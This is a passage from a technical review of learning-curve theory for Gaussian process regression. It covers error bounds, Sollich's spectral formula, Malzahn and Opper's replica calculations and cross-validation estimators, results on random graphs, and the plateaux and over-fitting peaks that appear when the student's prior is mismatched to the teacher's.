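Ferrari Trecate, Williams and Opper, in *Finite-dimensional approximation of Gaussian processes*, obtained an upper bound from a deliberately inferior student. It estimates the coefficient of each mode on its own, from a shrunken sum of the products φ_i(x_μ)y_μ. The full Gaussian process cannot do worse than this. If the prior variance is the same at every input, and hence equal to tr **Λ**, one can write their bound as

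ε ≤ Σ_i [1/λ_i + n/(σ² + tr **Λ** − λ_i)]⁻¹.

This has the same form as the other two expressions, with a different noise. The inferior student never subtracts what it has learnt about the other modes, so their full prior variance adds to its noise however large n is, whereas in the lower bound the other modes add no noise. Sollich's formula is close to the upper bound at small n and approaches the lower bound at large n.

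Plaskota's lower bound holds for every training set, not only on average. It assumes the student can measure any n weighted combinations of function values, whereas a real student sees the function at one input at a time. The best strategy is then to measure the leading modes directly. Without noise, the bound equals the sum of all eigenvalues beyond the nth, a result Micchelli and Wahba had found earlier.

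With equal eigenvalues and σ² = 0.05, the values are as follows.

| α | Opper–Vivarelli (lower) | Plaskota (lower) | Sollich's formula | Upper continuous approximation | Ferrari Trecate and colleagues (upper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

At α = 1 the bounds differ by a factor of ten, so they are little help in estimating the actual error.

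Williams and Vivarelli used a different method for inputs on a line. More data never raises the posterior variance, so the variance given only the nearest example is an upper bound. Averaging this variance over the distances between random inputs gives an upper bound on the learning curve. The bound is good for small n, but for σ² = 0.05 it never falls below 0.048, the posterior variance at the input of a single example. Using the nearest example on each side halves this minimum. Viering and Loog report a later bound by Lederer and colleagues that uses all the examples within some distance of the test input and converges to the correct value.

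### Two regimes

How fast the error ε falls depends on whether it is above or below the noise variance σ². When ε is well above σ², the noise hardly matters, and the student mainly needs examples from regions where it has no data. When ε is well below σ², the student already has examples everywhere, and further examples help average out the noise.

The formula turns this into exponents. Multiplying it by n/(σ² + ε) gives

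Σ_i nλ_i/(nλ_i + σ² + ε) = nε/(σ² + ε).

Each term on the left is close to 1 if the student has learnt that mode and close to 0 if it has not, so the sum counts the learnt modes. Without noise, this count is exactly n. With noise it is smaller, falling to n/2 when ε = σ² and n/10 when ε = σ²/9.

Now let the eigenvalues fall as a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−b) with b > 1. In the first regime the student has learnt about n modes, and the error is of the order of the variance in the remaining ones. Summing i^(−b) from n upwards gives

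ε ∝ n^(−(b−1)) while ε is well above σ².

In the second regime the student has learnt the modes with λ_i above σ²/n, of which there are about (n/σ²)^(1/b). Each still has an error of about σ²/n, and the unlearnt modes add a similar total, so that

ε ∝ (n/σ²)^(−(b−1)/b) once ε is well below σ².

The second exponent is always smaller than 1, however smooth the teacher is. It agrees with earlier exact results on the large-n behaviour. For inputs spread evenly over a line, the rates are:

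| Prior | b | While ε ≫ σ² | Once ε ≪ σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck (no derivative) | 2 | n^(−1) | n^(−1/2) |
| Once differentiable | 4 | n^(−3) | n^(−3/4) |
| Twice differentiable | 6 | n^(−5) | n^(−5/6) |
| Radial basis function (infinitely differentiable) | faster than any power | n exp(−π²l²n²/2) | n^(−1), up to logarithms |

Williams and Vivarelli observed the rates in the last column in simulations with up to 1,000 examples. The entry in the third column of the last row follows from counting modes. When the student has learnt n modes, the error is about n times the nth eigenvalue, and this kernel's eigenvalues fall as a Gaussian.

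For the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck prior with a short length scale, the sum over modes has a closed form:

ε = [1 + 2ln/(σ² + ε)]^(−1/2).

With l = 0.01 and σ² = 0.05, this gives an error of 0.45 after 100 examples and 0.20 after 300. The error falls to the noise variance only after about 2,000 examples, compared with about 170 for the smooth prior with the same l and σ². An asymptotic theory alone would therefore be useless for the rough prior at ordinary sample sizes.

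For the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck prior without noise, Sollich's formula has the right exponent at large n but is a quarter too low. A function from this prior is a Markov process, so only the nearest example on each side of a test input matters. In a short gap of length g between examples, the posterior variance averages g/(3l), and the gap containing a random test input has average length 2/n. The true error for large n is therefore 0.67/(nl), whereas Sollich's formula gives 0.50/(nl) and the Michelli–Wahba bound gives 0.20/(nl).

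Learning is slower in higher dimensions. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck prior in d dimensions has b = 1 + 1/d, so in two dimensions the error falls only as n^(−1/2) at first and as n^(−1/3) later. The smooth prior keeps its good exponents, but each example gives information only about a region of volume l^d, so covering the unit cube takes on the order of (1/l)^d examples. For l = 0.1, that is ten examples in one dimension and ten thousand in four.

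The second regime has firm mathematical support in one limit. Le Gratiet and Garnier (2012), in *Regularity dependence of the rate of convergence of the learning curve*, let the noise variance grow with the number of examples as nτ, and proved that the error then tends to Σ_i τλ_i/(τ + λ_i). This is the Opper–Vivarelli expression, and the proof covers kernels with infinitely many modes, which include the usual ones. Noise grows this way when someone spreads a fixed number of noisy simulation runs over more and more inputs, with fewer repetitions at each. Le Gratiet and Garnier used the resulting rate in a safety study of a system containing fissile material, where it predicted well how many more runs they would need to reach a given precision. They also showed that counting σ²/n for every mode above the threshold and the full eigenvalue for every mode below it gives this limiting error to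 within a factor of two.

### Simulations

Sollich and Halees simulated learning curves with up to 300 examples and compared them with the formula and the bounds. In most tests they drew inputs uniformly from the unit cube and let the kernel wrap around the cube's edges, so that all inputs were equivalent and the modes were simple waves. The prior variance was 1 throughout.

For the rough prior with σ² = 0.05, in one and two dimensions, both lower bounds were loose and the upper bound of Ferrari Trecate and colleagues was far too high. The Williams–Vivarelli bound, available only in one dimension, was tighter. Sollich's formula and the upper continuous approximation were closer to the simulated curve than any bound, one below it and one above. For the smooth prior in one dimension, the change of regime appeared within the 300 examples, and Sollich's formula followed it. In four dimensions,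 with l = 0.3, lowering σ² from 0.05 to 0.001 made the Opper–Vivarelli bound much looser, as expected.

The formula is most accurate when the noise is large. In Sollich's earlier one-dimensional tests with σ² = 0.1 and l = 0.1, its predictions were indistinguishable from the simulation results on the plots. At σ² = 0.001 the predicted curve still had the right overall shape, with the largest errors in the crossover between the two regimes.

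Simulations with Gaussian-distributed inputs disproved Sollich's 1999 conjecture that, at least for kernels that depend only on x − x′, the two approximations are true bounds. In four dimensions with the smooth prior, the simulated error fell visibly below the formula for small n, so the formula is not a lower bound. In one dimension, the formula stayed below the simulated curve but matched its shape less well than for uniform inputs. Examples are dense near the centre of a Gaussian distribution and sparse in its tails, so the student's error varies across inputs, but the formula uses a single value, ε, for the uncertainty at every input.

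Of the two approximations behind the formula, treating n as continuous has little effect. Sollich and Halees calculated the leading correction and found it to be about 1% of the error or less. Taking the averages separately is the more serious approximation, and it is hard to correct. The next correction requires averages of products of four modes, which the eigenvalues do not determine, and computing it leads to an endless series of further unknown averages.

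### The same spectrum with a different learning curve

Could a cleverer formula do better with the same information? Sollich and Halees answered with an example that they could solve exactly. The inputs are a set of separate points, and the outputs at different points are independent under the prior. An example then teaches the student about the point where it falls and nothing about any other. If point j has probability p_j and prior variance c_j, its eigenvalue is c_j p_j, so one can choose these numbers to reproduce any spectrum at all. The error for a training set that contains point j n_j times is

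ε = Σ_j λ_j σ²/(σ² + n_j c_j).

Take again N equal eigenvalues of 1/N, but now let the inputs be N equally likely points, each with prior variance 1. For large N, the number of training examples at a point has a Poisson distribution with mean α. At α = 1, 37% of the points have no examples, so the error there is still the prior variance of 1. With σ² = 0.05, the exact errors at α = 0.5, 1 and 2 are 0.62, 0.39 and 0.16. Linear regression with the same eigenvalues and noise has errors of 0.54, 0.20 and 0.046 at those values of α. Therefore no formula that uses only the spectrum, the noise and α can be right for both.

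The update for one example shows where the separate averages go wrong. In linear regression with many independent inputs, the student is about equally uncertain at every new input, so the denominator σ² + ψᵀ**G**ψ is nearly constant and averaging it separately causes little error. With separate points, much of the data falls on points that have already appeared. The denominator then varies between examples, because the student's variance at the next input is 1 if that point has not appeared before and at most 0.048 if it has.

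A prior without any correlations may seem unrealistic, so Sollich and Halees compared one with the smooth kernel. They gave the separate points the kernel's spectrum in four dimensions, with l = 0.3 and σ² = 0.05, and compared the result with their simulation of the actual kernel. The two curves differed clearly despite the shared spectrum. The curve for separate points also lay well above the upper continuous approximation, which disproved the other half of Sollich's conjecture.

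The problem is worse when the points have unequal probabilities. Suppose one point has probability 0.999 and an eigenvalue of 0.01, and the remaining probability and a total eigenvalue of 0.99 are spread over a great many rare points. After a hundred examples the student knows the common point well, but the error is still about 0.99. The same construction works for any spectrum with a small eigenvalue, so the spectrum alone gives no useful upper bound on the learning curve. The construction needs a prior variance about 100,000 times larger at the rare points than at the common one, which is hardly realistic, but it explains why the upper bounds above use other properties of the kernel or its modes. Plaskota's lower bound has little room for improvement as a bound for single training sets, because the luckiest training sets in the example come close to it when the prior variances are equal.

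Sollich and Halees left open for which kernels and inputs the spectrum is enough to predict the learning curve. Later work has partly answered this by showing that it is enough when the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) shows that under a strong ridge, real kernel features and independent Gaussian ones give the same asymptotic error, which depends only on how the eigenvalues decay. This is consistent with the accuracy of Sollich's formula at large noise. For weaker ridges, the Gaussian property is often still assumed. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) lists this assumption and the finite number of examples among the sources of error in its predictions, and relies on experiments to check both.

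In one setting, functions on the vertices of large random graphs, physicists have successfully used more than the kernel's spectrum to predict learning curves. Urry and Sollich (2012), in *Random Walk Kernels and Learning Curves for Gaussian Process Regression*, studied a kernel that measures how easily a random walker gets from one vertex to another. The eigenvalue formula was accurate only at the beginning and end of the learning curve, so they replaced it with belief propagation, a version of the cavity method in which each vertex combines information from its neighbours. Large random graphs contain few short loops, so the information from different neighbours is almost independent. The new predictions agreed well with simulations along the whole curve, and Urry and Sollich expect them to become exact as the graph grows.

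## The replica calculation for Gaussian processes

Sollich's derivation of the spectral formula has two restrictions. It starts from an exact expression for the effect of one more example, which exists only for Gaussian noise, and it averages over all teachers in the prior, so it cannot give the learning curve for one particular function. Between 2000 and 2002 Dörthe Malzahn and Manfred Opper removed both restrictions with the replica method. Unlike the replica calculations for perceptrons and support vector machines, theirs does not need high-dimensional inputs. *Learning curves for Gaussian processes regression*, which presents the first version, averages the result over teachers from the prior and obtains the same equations as Sollich.

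### A fluctuating number of examples

Let h(f(x), y) be the cost of one example, which is (y − f(x))²/2σ² for Gaussian noise. The partition function Z is the prior average of exp(−Σ_μ h(f(x_μ), y_μ)). Because the examples are independent, each contributes the same factor to the average of Z^s over training sets:

⟨Z^s⟩ = ⟨Aⁿ⟩_prior, with A = ⟨exp(−Σ_a h(f_a(x), y))⟩_(x,y),

where a runs over the s replicas. The difficulty lies in the power n. Written as exp(n log A), it contains the logarithm of an average over all inputs, which ties the function values at different inputs together.

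Malzahn and Opper, in *A Variational Approach to Learning Curves*, remove the logarithm by letting the number of examples, N, fluctuate. If N has a Poisson distribution with mean n, the average of A^N is exp(n(A − 1)), and the exponent is an average over inputs of terms that each involve only one input. Physicists call this a grand-canonical ensemble, after the treatment of a gas that exchanges particles with its surroundings. The theory neglects the variation in N, which is about √n, or 10% of the mean when n = 100.

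### The quadratic approximation

The prior is Gaussian, but the exponent −H = nA contains exponentials of the functions, so the integral has no closed form. Malzahn and Opper replace H by a trial Hamiltonian that is quadratic in the functions:

H₀ = ⟨½ Σ_ab Q̂_ab(x) f_a(x) f_b(x) + Σ_a R̂_a(x) f_a(x)⟩_x.

They choose the coefficients Q̂ and R̂ to minimise

−log ⟨exp(−H₀)⟩_prior + ⟨H − H₀⟩₀,

where the last average uses the Gaussian distribution that H₀ defines. For any whole number of replicas this expression is an upper bound on −log ⟨exp(−H)⟩_prior. The limit s → 0 destroys the guarantee, but physicists had already used the method successfully for polymers and for interfaces in random materials. The coefficients depend on x, so the approximation can adapt to an uneven input distribution.

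For regression the posterior is already Gaussian, and the approximation concerns only the average over training sets. With replica symmetry, three functions describe the outcome. R(x) is the average prediction at x, V(x, x′) is the covariance of the predictions across training sets, and G(x, x′) is the average posterior covariance. Write v(x) = G(x, x) for the average posterior variance and p(x) for the input density. The variational equations for regression then give

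G = (K⁻¹ + U)⁻¹, where U multiplies a function by n p(x)/(σ² + v(x)).

This is the posterior covariance of a student that receives measurements spread smoothly over all inputs, with noise variance σ² + v(x) instead of σ². When v is constant, solving the equation mode by mode gives the spectral formula. The general equation also covers a v that varies with the input.

### One teacher, and the spread between training sets

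Let the teacher now be a fixed function with mode coefficients f*_i, and let inputs be uniform and the kernel periodic, so that v is constant. Write κ = σ² + v. The average student recovers a fraction nλ_i/(nλ_i + κ) of each coefficient, and the equations for R and V reduce to

ε + σ² = [σ² + Σ_i f*_i² κ²/(nλ_i + κ)²] / (1 − γ), with γ = (1/n) Σ_i n²λ_i²/(nλ_i + κ)².

The sum over f*_i² is the error of the average prediction, and dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Replacing each f*_i² with its prior variance λ_i gives ε = v again.

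Malzahn and Opper tested the fixed-teacher theory on two teachers, a sine wave and a random function from the prior, using a smooth kernel with length scale l = 0.1, noise variance 0.01 and up to 200 examples. For both teachers, the predicted error was inaccurate with few examples but became very accurate with more.

The same framework predicts how much the error varies from one training set to another. Its variance is the average over pairs of test inputs of

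4b(x)b(x′)V(x, x′) + 2V(x, x′)²,

where b(x) is the average prediction minus the teacher. If M modes contribute equally to the scatter and b is negligible, the relative spread of the error is √(2/M). In the test above, the student has learnt about 12 modes after 100 examples. The predicted error is then about 0.0014, with a spread of about 40%. Malzahn and Opper compared both the mean and the spread with simulations of this kind and again found the theory very accurate for large n. In the thermodynamic limit M goes to infinity and the spread vanishes, but for a smooth function on a line an average learning curve is only a rough guide to what one training set will give.

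### Corrections, and why low noise is hard

The variational free energy is the start of a series in H − H₀, so the next term measures the quality of the approximation. Malzahn and Opper calculated this term in one dimension for noise variances of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0001, and found that it had the same general form as the true discrepancy in simulations. The discrepancy was largest at medium numbers of examples and grew as the noise fell. According to the calculation in *Learning curves for Gaussian processes regression*, the correction to the free energy stays finite for large n while the leading term keeps growing.

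The role of the noise is easiest to see when all outputs are zero and the replicas enter H through exp(−Σ_a f_a(x)²/2σ²). When the typical f_a(x) is small compared with σ, this is close to the quadratic 1 − Σ_a f_a(x)²/2σ², and the trial Hamiltonian fits it well. That is the case when the noise is large, or when there are so many examples that the posterior variance is far below σ². With little noise and few examples, the exponential is sharply peaked. The examples fix the function almost completely where they fall and leave it free in the gaps between them, so the error depends on how many examples happen to land in each region, but a quadratic H₀ contains only their average density.

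The spectral formula clearly fails in Sollich and Halees's example of separate, equally likely points. Without noise, the true error at α examples per point is e^(−α), the share of points without an example, but the formula gives 1 − α up to α = 1 and zero beyond that. Malzahn and Opper acknowledge that, without noise, the error they predict decays at the wrong rate for some priors with slowly falling eigenvalues.

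### From training error to test error

A practitioner does not know the teacher or the input distribution, so cannot calculate any of these curves. Malzahn and Opper therefore looked for relations between measurable quantities that do not involve the teacher or the input distribution explicitly.

The idea can be checked with a single example. Suppose a student who has not seen the example (x, y) predicts m at x, with posterior variance v. After training on it, the student predicts m + v(y − m)/(σ² + v). The difference between output and prediction has shrunk by a factor 1 + v/σ², and so has the posterior variance at x. For each training set this is exact, with v calculated from the other n − 1 examples. The replica calculation replaces that v by its average over training sets, v(x), and gives

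training variance = ⟨v(x)/(1 + v(x)/σ²)⟩_x,

training error = ⟨ε_y(x)/(1 + v(x)/σ²)²⟩_x.

The training variance is the posterior variance averaged over the training inputs, the training error is the mean squared difference between the predictions and training outputs, and ε_y(x) is the squared test error at x, measured against noisy outputs.

Malzahn and Opper derive both relations from the free energy. Its derivative with respect to 1/σ² equals n/2 times the sum of training error and training variance. Since the variational free energy is stationary in all its coefficients, only its explicit dependence on σ² contributes, through the term

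(n/2) ⟨log(1 + v(x)/σ²) + ε_y(x)/(σ² + v(x))⟩_x.

Differentiating gives the sum of the two right-hand sides above. Setting all outputs to zero removes the errors and leaves the relation for the variance, which holds for any outputs because the variance does not depend on them.

Neither relation mentions the teacher or the kernel, and σ² is the noise variance that the student assumes, so they should hold even if the prior is wrong. Malzahn and Opper (2001), in *Learning curves for Gaussian processes models*, call such relations universal because they are independent of the input distribution. (The kernel-independent learning curves of support vector machines on noisy rules are universal in a different sense.)

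When v is constant, the training error is the noisy test error divided by (1 + v/σ²)². Take σ² = 0.05, a correct prior and v = 0.20. The test error against noisy outputs is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, the divisor is 5² = 25, and the training error is 0.01. A student who judged the fit by the training error would think it 25 times better than it is. The two errors approach the noise variance from opposite sides:

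| Posterior variance v | Noisy test error | Training error | Training variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Malzahn and Opper checked the relations in simulations with a smooth periodic kernel and uniform inputs in one, two and three dimensions. For the variance, they also tested inputs that lay close to a two-dimensional surface in four dimensions. Both relations held once there were enough examples, and they were more accurate in higher dimensions, where more examples influence each prediction. They also report good agreement, even for small training sets, on two standard real datasets, Abalone (the age of shellfish) and Boston Housing (house prices), but give no figures for them.

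The relations also involve v(x) at new inputs, which is one obstacle to using them in practice. However, v(x) can be calculated without outputs, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it.

### Cross-validation by another route

Solving the single-example argument for the unseen prediction removes even that need. If v_μ is the posterior variance at training input x_μ after training, the error that the student would make there without the example is

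(y_μ − f(x_μ)) / (1 − v_μ/σ²).

Averaging the squares gives the leave-one-out cross-validation estimate without retraining. Malzahn and Opper (2002), in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, obtained this estimator from the replica calculation and noted that for squared errors it is the exact leave-one-out formula already known in statistics. They used it to choose kernel widths. On Boston Housing with 50 training examples, and in classifying sonar echoes, the estimate followed the measured test error well as the width varied.

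Generalised cross-validation, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, replaces each v_μ in the denominator by the average over the training set. When v is constant, this is the same as inverting Malzahn and Opper's relation. In the worked example the training variance is 0.04, so the denominator is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and 0.01/0.04 gives back the test error of 0.25. In terms of the kernel matrix, with δ = σ², the estimate is

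(1/n) **y**ᵀ(**K** + δI)⁻²**y** / [(1/n) tr (**K** + δI)⁻¹]².

Jacot and colleagues proposed this same expression in 2020 as the kernel alignment risk estimator. They divide both the kernel matrix and the ridge by n, which leaves the value unchanged. They argue for it differently, assuming that only the first two moments of the observations matter when n is large. Their effective ridge corresponds to κ = σ² + v.

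Averaging the denominators can give a poor estimate of the test error when the uncertainty varies between inputs. Let v be 0.20 for half of the inputs and almost zero for the other half, again with σ² = 0.05. The noisy test error is 0.15 and the training error is 0.03. The training variance averages 0.02, so generalised cross-validation gives 0.03/0.6² = 0.083, just over half the true value. The leave-one-out formula and Malzahn and Opper's relation with v(x) inside the average both give 0.15.

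### Support vector machines and resampling

For regression, then, the replica method reaches by a long route an estimator that elementary algebra also provides. It has more to offer for models without such algebra. A hard-margin support vector machine fits the framework if h is zero for y f(x) ≥ 1 and infinite otherwise, and if the prior variance shrinks to zero so that only the shortest weight vector survives. Malzahn and Opper find that the average of |w|², the inverse squared margin, is

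n ⟨(1 − y f(x))₊ / χ(x)⟩,

where f(x) is the output on a new example (x, y), and χ(x) corresponds to the order parameter χ of Dietrich and colleagues but varies with the input. The formula extends Gardner's result for the perceptron's margin to any kernel and data distribution. On medical records with 7 input components and sonar data with 60, it became more accurate as the training set grew from 4 to 100 examples, and it did better in the higher dimension. That is encouraging, because an infinitely steep cost is a hard test for a quadratic approximation.

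The bootstrap replaces the unknown data distribution with the known sample of N examples. It draws new training sets from this sample at random, with replacement, and tests each trained machine on the examples left out. This normally requires retraining the machine many times. Malzahn and Opper, in *A Statistical Mechanics Approach to Approximate Analytical Bootstrap Averages*, replace the retraining with a replica calculation in which each example appears a Poisson-distributed number of times. For Gaussian process regression on 1,000 Abalone examples, the results agreed well with brute-force resampling when the new sets were no larger than the original, but the quadratic approximation was less accurate for larger sets.

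A refinement named after Thouless, Anderson and Palmer assumes a Gaussian distribution only for the output at an input whose example has been removed. Malzahn and Opper (2003) report good accuracy with it for regression in *An Approximate Analytical Approach to Resampling Averages*. They applied it to hard-margin machines on four data sets in *Approximate Analytical Bootstrap Averages for Support Vector Classifiers*. With broad kernels, the predicted error was very accurate and reproduced a non-monotonic learning curve on one data set. Solving the equations for these kernels took no longer than training a single machine. With narrow kernels, where few neighbours influence each output, the predicted error was only a reasonable estimate.

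When the resampled sets become very large, they contain every example, and the estimate becomes an approximate leave-one-out error. It counts a support vector as a mistake only if its coefficient a_μ exceeds the matching diagonal element of the inverse kernel matrix of the support vectors. This refines Vapnik's bound, which counts every support vector, but it is an approximation and not a guarantee. *Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models* (2025) extends the quadratic approximation to models with a fixed set of parameters.

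### Random graphs, where replicas are exact

The quadratic approximation is a choice, and on large random graphs the replica method can do without it. Urry and Sollich (2012), in *Replica theory for learning curves for Gaussian processes on random graphs*, study functions on the vertices of such graphs. Their kernel describes a walker who makes p attempts to move and succeeds in each with probability 1/a. With uniform sampling, the number of examples k at a vertex has a Poisson distribution whose mean ν is the number of examples per vertex. Malzahn and Opper's approximation keeps only part of this distribution. Urry and Sollich instead average over graphs first and carry the full distribution through to the final equations, where the error takes a simple form:

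ε = ⟨1/(k/σ² + 1/c)⟩.

Here c is the variance that the function value at a vertex would have if the student were trained on all the examples except those at that vertex. It varies between vertices, and solving a self-consistency condition numerically gives its distribution. The result is exact for large graphs for the same reason that belief propagation is, and the two methods agree.

In simulations on graphs with 500 vertices, a = 2 and p = 10, the replica curves were accurate throughout. The spectral formula's error grew as the noise fell and was largest around one example per vertex. At that point, some vertices have examples on them or nearby and others do not, and a quadratic H₀ leaves out this fluctuation.

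The formula can predict the scaling correctly even where its exact values are wrong. On graphs where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, it predicts that learning curves for long walks of different lengths p coincide when plotted against νp^(3/2). Doubling p should therefore reduce the number of examples needed to reach the same error by a factor of 2.8. Urry and Sollich found that simulated curves approach this behaviour even for p between 5 and 20.

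The exact result requires a kernel scaled by one constant for the whole graph. This leaves the prior variance very uneven. On a random graph with an average of three neighbours per vertex, a few vertices had about 15 times the mean variance. Giving every vertex the same prior variance is more sensible, but each vertex's scaling factor then depends on the entire graph. Urry and Sollich handle this with a second set of replicas and one further approximation. Their prediction agrees so well with simulations that they wonder whether it is exact, but they have no proof.

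Equal prior variances also add a shoulder to the learning curve near ν = 1. About 5% of the vertices in such a graph have no neighbours, and the student can learn about each of these only from examples at that vertex. When noise is low, these vertices contribute about 0.05e^(−ν) to the error, and for a while this is most of the error that remains. The two ways of scaling the kernel are therefore different assumptions about the teacher. Urry and Sollich find that when the student's assumption doesn't match the teacher, the error can rise to a maximum before it falls.

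## Gaussian process regression when the prior is wrong

With a correct prior, an extra example never raises the expected error. A wrong prior removes this guarantee, and the learning curve can rise and fall several times or flatten out long before the student has learnt the rule. *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (Sollich, 2001) predicted these effects by extending the spectral formula to a student whose kernel and noise level differ from the teacher's.

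### The learning curve under mismatch

The teacher is a random function from a Gaussian process with eigenvalues λ∗_i, and its outputs have noise of variance σ∗². The student assumes eigenvalues λ_i and noise variance σ². The teacher's and student's kernels have the same modes φ_i. This condition holds for any two kernels that depend only on x·x′ when the inputs are binary, and for any two periodic kernels that depend only on x − x′ when the inputs are uniform.

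The exact error contains averages of the form tr(**GMG**), where **G** is the student's posterior covariance matrix and **M** is a diagonal matrix built from the eigenvalues. Sollich adds w**M** to the inverse of **G**, repeats the earlier argument about one extra example, and differentiates the result at w = 0. After some algebra the learning curve becomes

ε = [Σ_i λ∗_i κ²/(nλ_i + κ)² + γσ∗²] / (1 − γ), with γ = (1/n) Σ_i n²λ_i²/(nλ_i + κ)².

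As before, κ = σ² + v, where v is the student's average posterior variance and solves v = Σ_i λ_iκ/(nλ_i + κ). This is Malzahn and Opper's formula for a fixed teacher, averaged over the teacher's prior and with the true noise in place of the assumed noise.

The sum over λ∗_i is the part of the teacher that the average student misses. The term γσ∗² is the error from fitting noise. The student has fitted roughly nγ modes, and each contributes about σ∗²/n to this term. The denominator enlarges both terms, because the parts of the teacher that the student has not learnt also disturb its estimates of the other parts. If γ is close to 1, the student is fitting almost as many modes as it has examples, and the error can become very large.

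When student and teacher match, the formula reduces to ε = v. Otherwise v is only the error that the student expects.

### Plateaux set by the teacher

For binary inputs with d components, let g_j and g∗_j be the variance that the student and teacher assign to the N_j ≈ d^j/j! modes of degree j. As d grows with n = αN_L, which is of order d^L, the student learns every degree below L perfectly and none above it, as in classification.

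The degrees above L still matter. Write g_> and g∗_> for their total variance. The teacher's high-degree part takes nearly unrelated values at different inputs, so with this many examples no student can tell it from noise. The student's own high-degree part again acts like extra noise of variance g_>. What remains is linear regression for N_L coefficients, with the effective noise levels

teacher: (g∗_> + σ∗²)/g∗_L, student: (g_> + σ²)/g_L.

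If r(α) is the error of linear regression at these two noise levels, the learning curve in stage L is

ε = g∗_> + g∗_L r(α).

A separate replica calculation shows that this is exact for infinite d. For large α, r(α) approaches the teacher's effective noise divided by α, which gives

ε ≈ g∗_> + (g∗_> + σ∗²)/α.

The student's kernel and assumed noise have dropped out. The teacher alone determines the height of each plateau and the final approach to it.

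The plateau heights are easy to calculate for a radial basis function kernel. On binary inputs the kernel equals exp(−c(1 − x·x′/d)) with c = d/l², so g_j = e^(−c) c^j/j!. A teacher with length scale √d has c = 1, which puts the plateaux at 0.63 after the student learns the constant mode, then at 0.26, 0.08 and 0.02 after it learns degrees 1, 2 and 3.

### Many over-fitting peaks

Linear regression has a peak near α = 1 when the student assumes much less noise than there is. Here each stage is a separate linear regression, so each can have its own peak. Sollich illustrated this with the teacher just described, noise of variance σ∗² = 1, and a student with twice the correct length scale. For a student that assumes a noise variance of σ² = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives the following values at infinite d.

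| Stage L | Teacher's effective noise | Student's effective noise | Error at α = 1 | Next plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 0.09 | 1.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 0.12 | 1.09 | 0.02 |

A student that always predicts zero has an error of 1, so at all three peaks the examples have done more harm than good.

Sollich simulated this case at d = 10, with σ² between 10⁻⁴ and 1. The simulated curves had up to three peaks. The theory described these curves very well, even though its predictions at d = 10 are still far from their limit for infinite d. If the student assumes the correct noise variance of 1, its effective noise in the first stage is 5.3, above the teacher's 3.4, and the formula predicts no peak there.

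But knowing the noise level does not always prevent over-fitting. Suppose the outputs have no noise and the student correctly assumes σ² = 0, but its length scale is ten times too long. Its prior then assigns almost no variance to high degrees. In the first stage its effective noise is 0.005, while the teacher's is 0.72, all of it from degrees still to be learnt. The errors at α = 1 in the first three stages are 2.0, 0.74 and 0.20, each more than twice the height of the plateau before it. An even longer length scale produces peaks in more stages, so the number of peaks has no limit.

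Mismatch peaks can also come from a small part of the input space. Urry and Sollich examined one on random graphs, where student and teacher scaled the same kernel differently. They transformed the training outputs so that each would have variance 1 under the student's prior. Near the peak, they found that the regions of the graph corresponding to the largest transformed outputs contributed most of the excess error.

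### Assuming too little noise in one dimension

For inputs on a line, the eigenvalues fall smoothly and the stages merge. We assume the eigenvalues follow power laws, λ_i ∝ i^(−b) for the student and λ∗_i ∝ i^(−b∗) for the teacher. As before, the exponent is 2 for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, 4 for the once-differentiable kernel and effectively infinite for the radial basis function kernel.

While v is well above σ², the student treats the data as almost noise-free and fits as many modes as the examples allow. Evaluating the sums for a power law then gives γ = 1 − 1/b, whatever n is. The share of the noise that ends up in the predictions therefore stays constant, and

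ε ≈ (b − 1)σ∗² + constant × n^(−(b∗−1)).

The second term soon vanishes and leaves a plateau. With a correct prior the plateau would not be noticeable, because v is then far above the noise variance throughout this regime. The plateau ends when v falls to σ², which takes about 1/(lσ²) examples for an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck student. With l = 0.1, that is 100 examples if σ² = 0.1 and 10,000 if σ² = 0.001. If σ² = 0, the plateau never ends, because a Gaussian process with infinitely many modes can fit any amount of noisy data perfectly without learning the teacher.

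Sollich confirmed the plateau in simulations with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck student, a once-differentiable teacher and σ∗² = 0.1. On the plateau, the student's own error estimate, v, is far too low. With σ² = 0.001 and 1,000 examples, v is 0.006, while the formula gives an actual error of 0.074.

The formula for the height of the plateau is only approximate. For an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck student it gives σ∗². But with σ² = 0 and many examples, this student's prediction is nearly a straight line between neighbouring outputs, and the noise on such a line has an average variance of ⅔σ∗². The formula predicts a higher plateau for smoother students, reaching 3σ∗² for b = 4. The simulations with a radial basis function student at σ² = 0.001 also had over-fitting peaks.

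### Assuming the wrong smoothness

Once v is well below σ², the student has learnt about (n/σ²)^(1/b) modes, as it would with a correct prior. The noise in them adds an error that falls as n^(−(b−1)/b), while the teacher's variance in the remaining modes falls as n^(−(b∗−1)/b). The slower of the two decays determines the learning curve:

- If the student is rougher than the teacher (b < b∗), the exponent is (b − 1)/b, and the teacher's smoothness has no effect on it.
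- If the student is smoother (b > b∗), the exponent is (b∗ − 1)/b.

| Student | Teacher | Error for large n | Increase in n for a tenfold lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4 | b∗ = 4 | n^(−3/4) | 22 times |
| b = 2 | b∗ = 4 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| b = 2 | b∗ = 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| b = 4 | b∗ = 2 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Radial basis function | b∗ = 2 | (log n)^(−1/2) | unattainable in practice |

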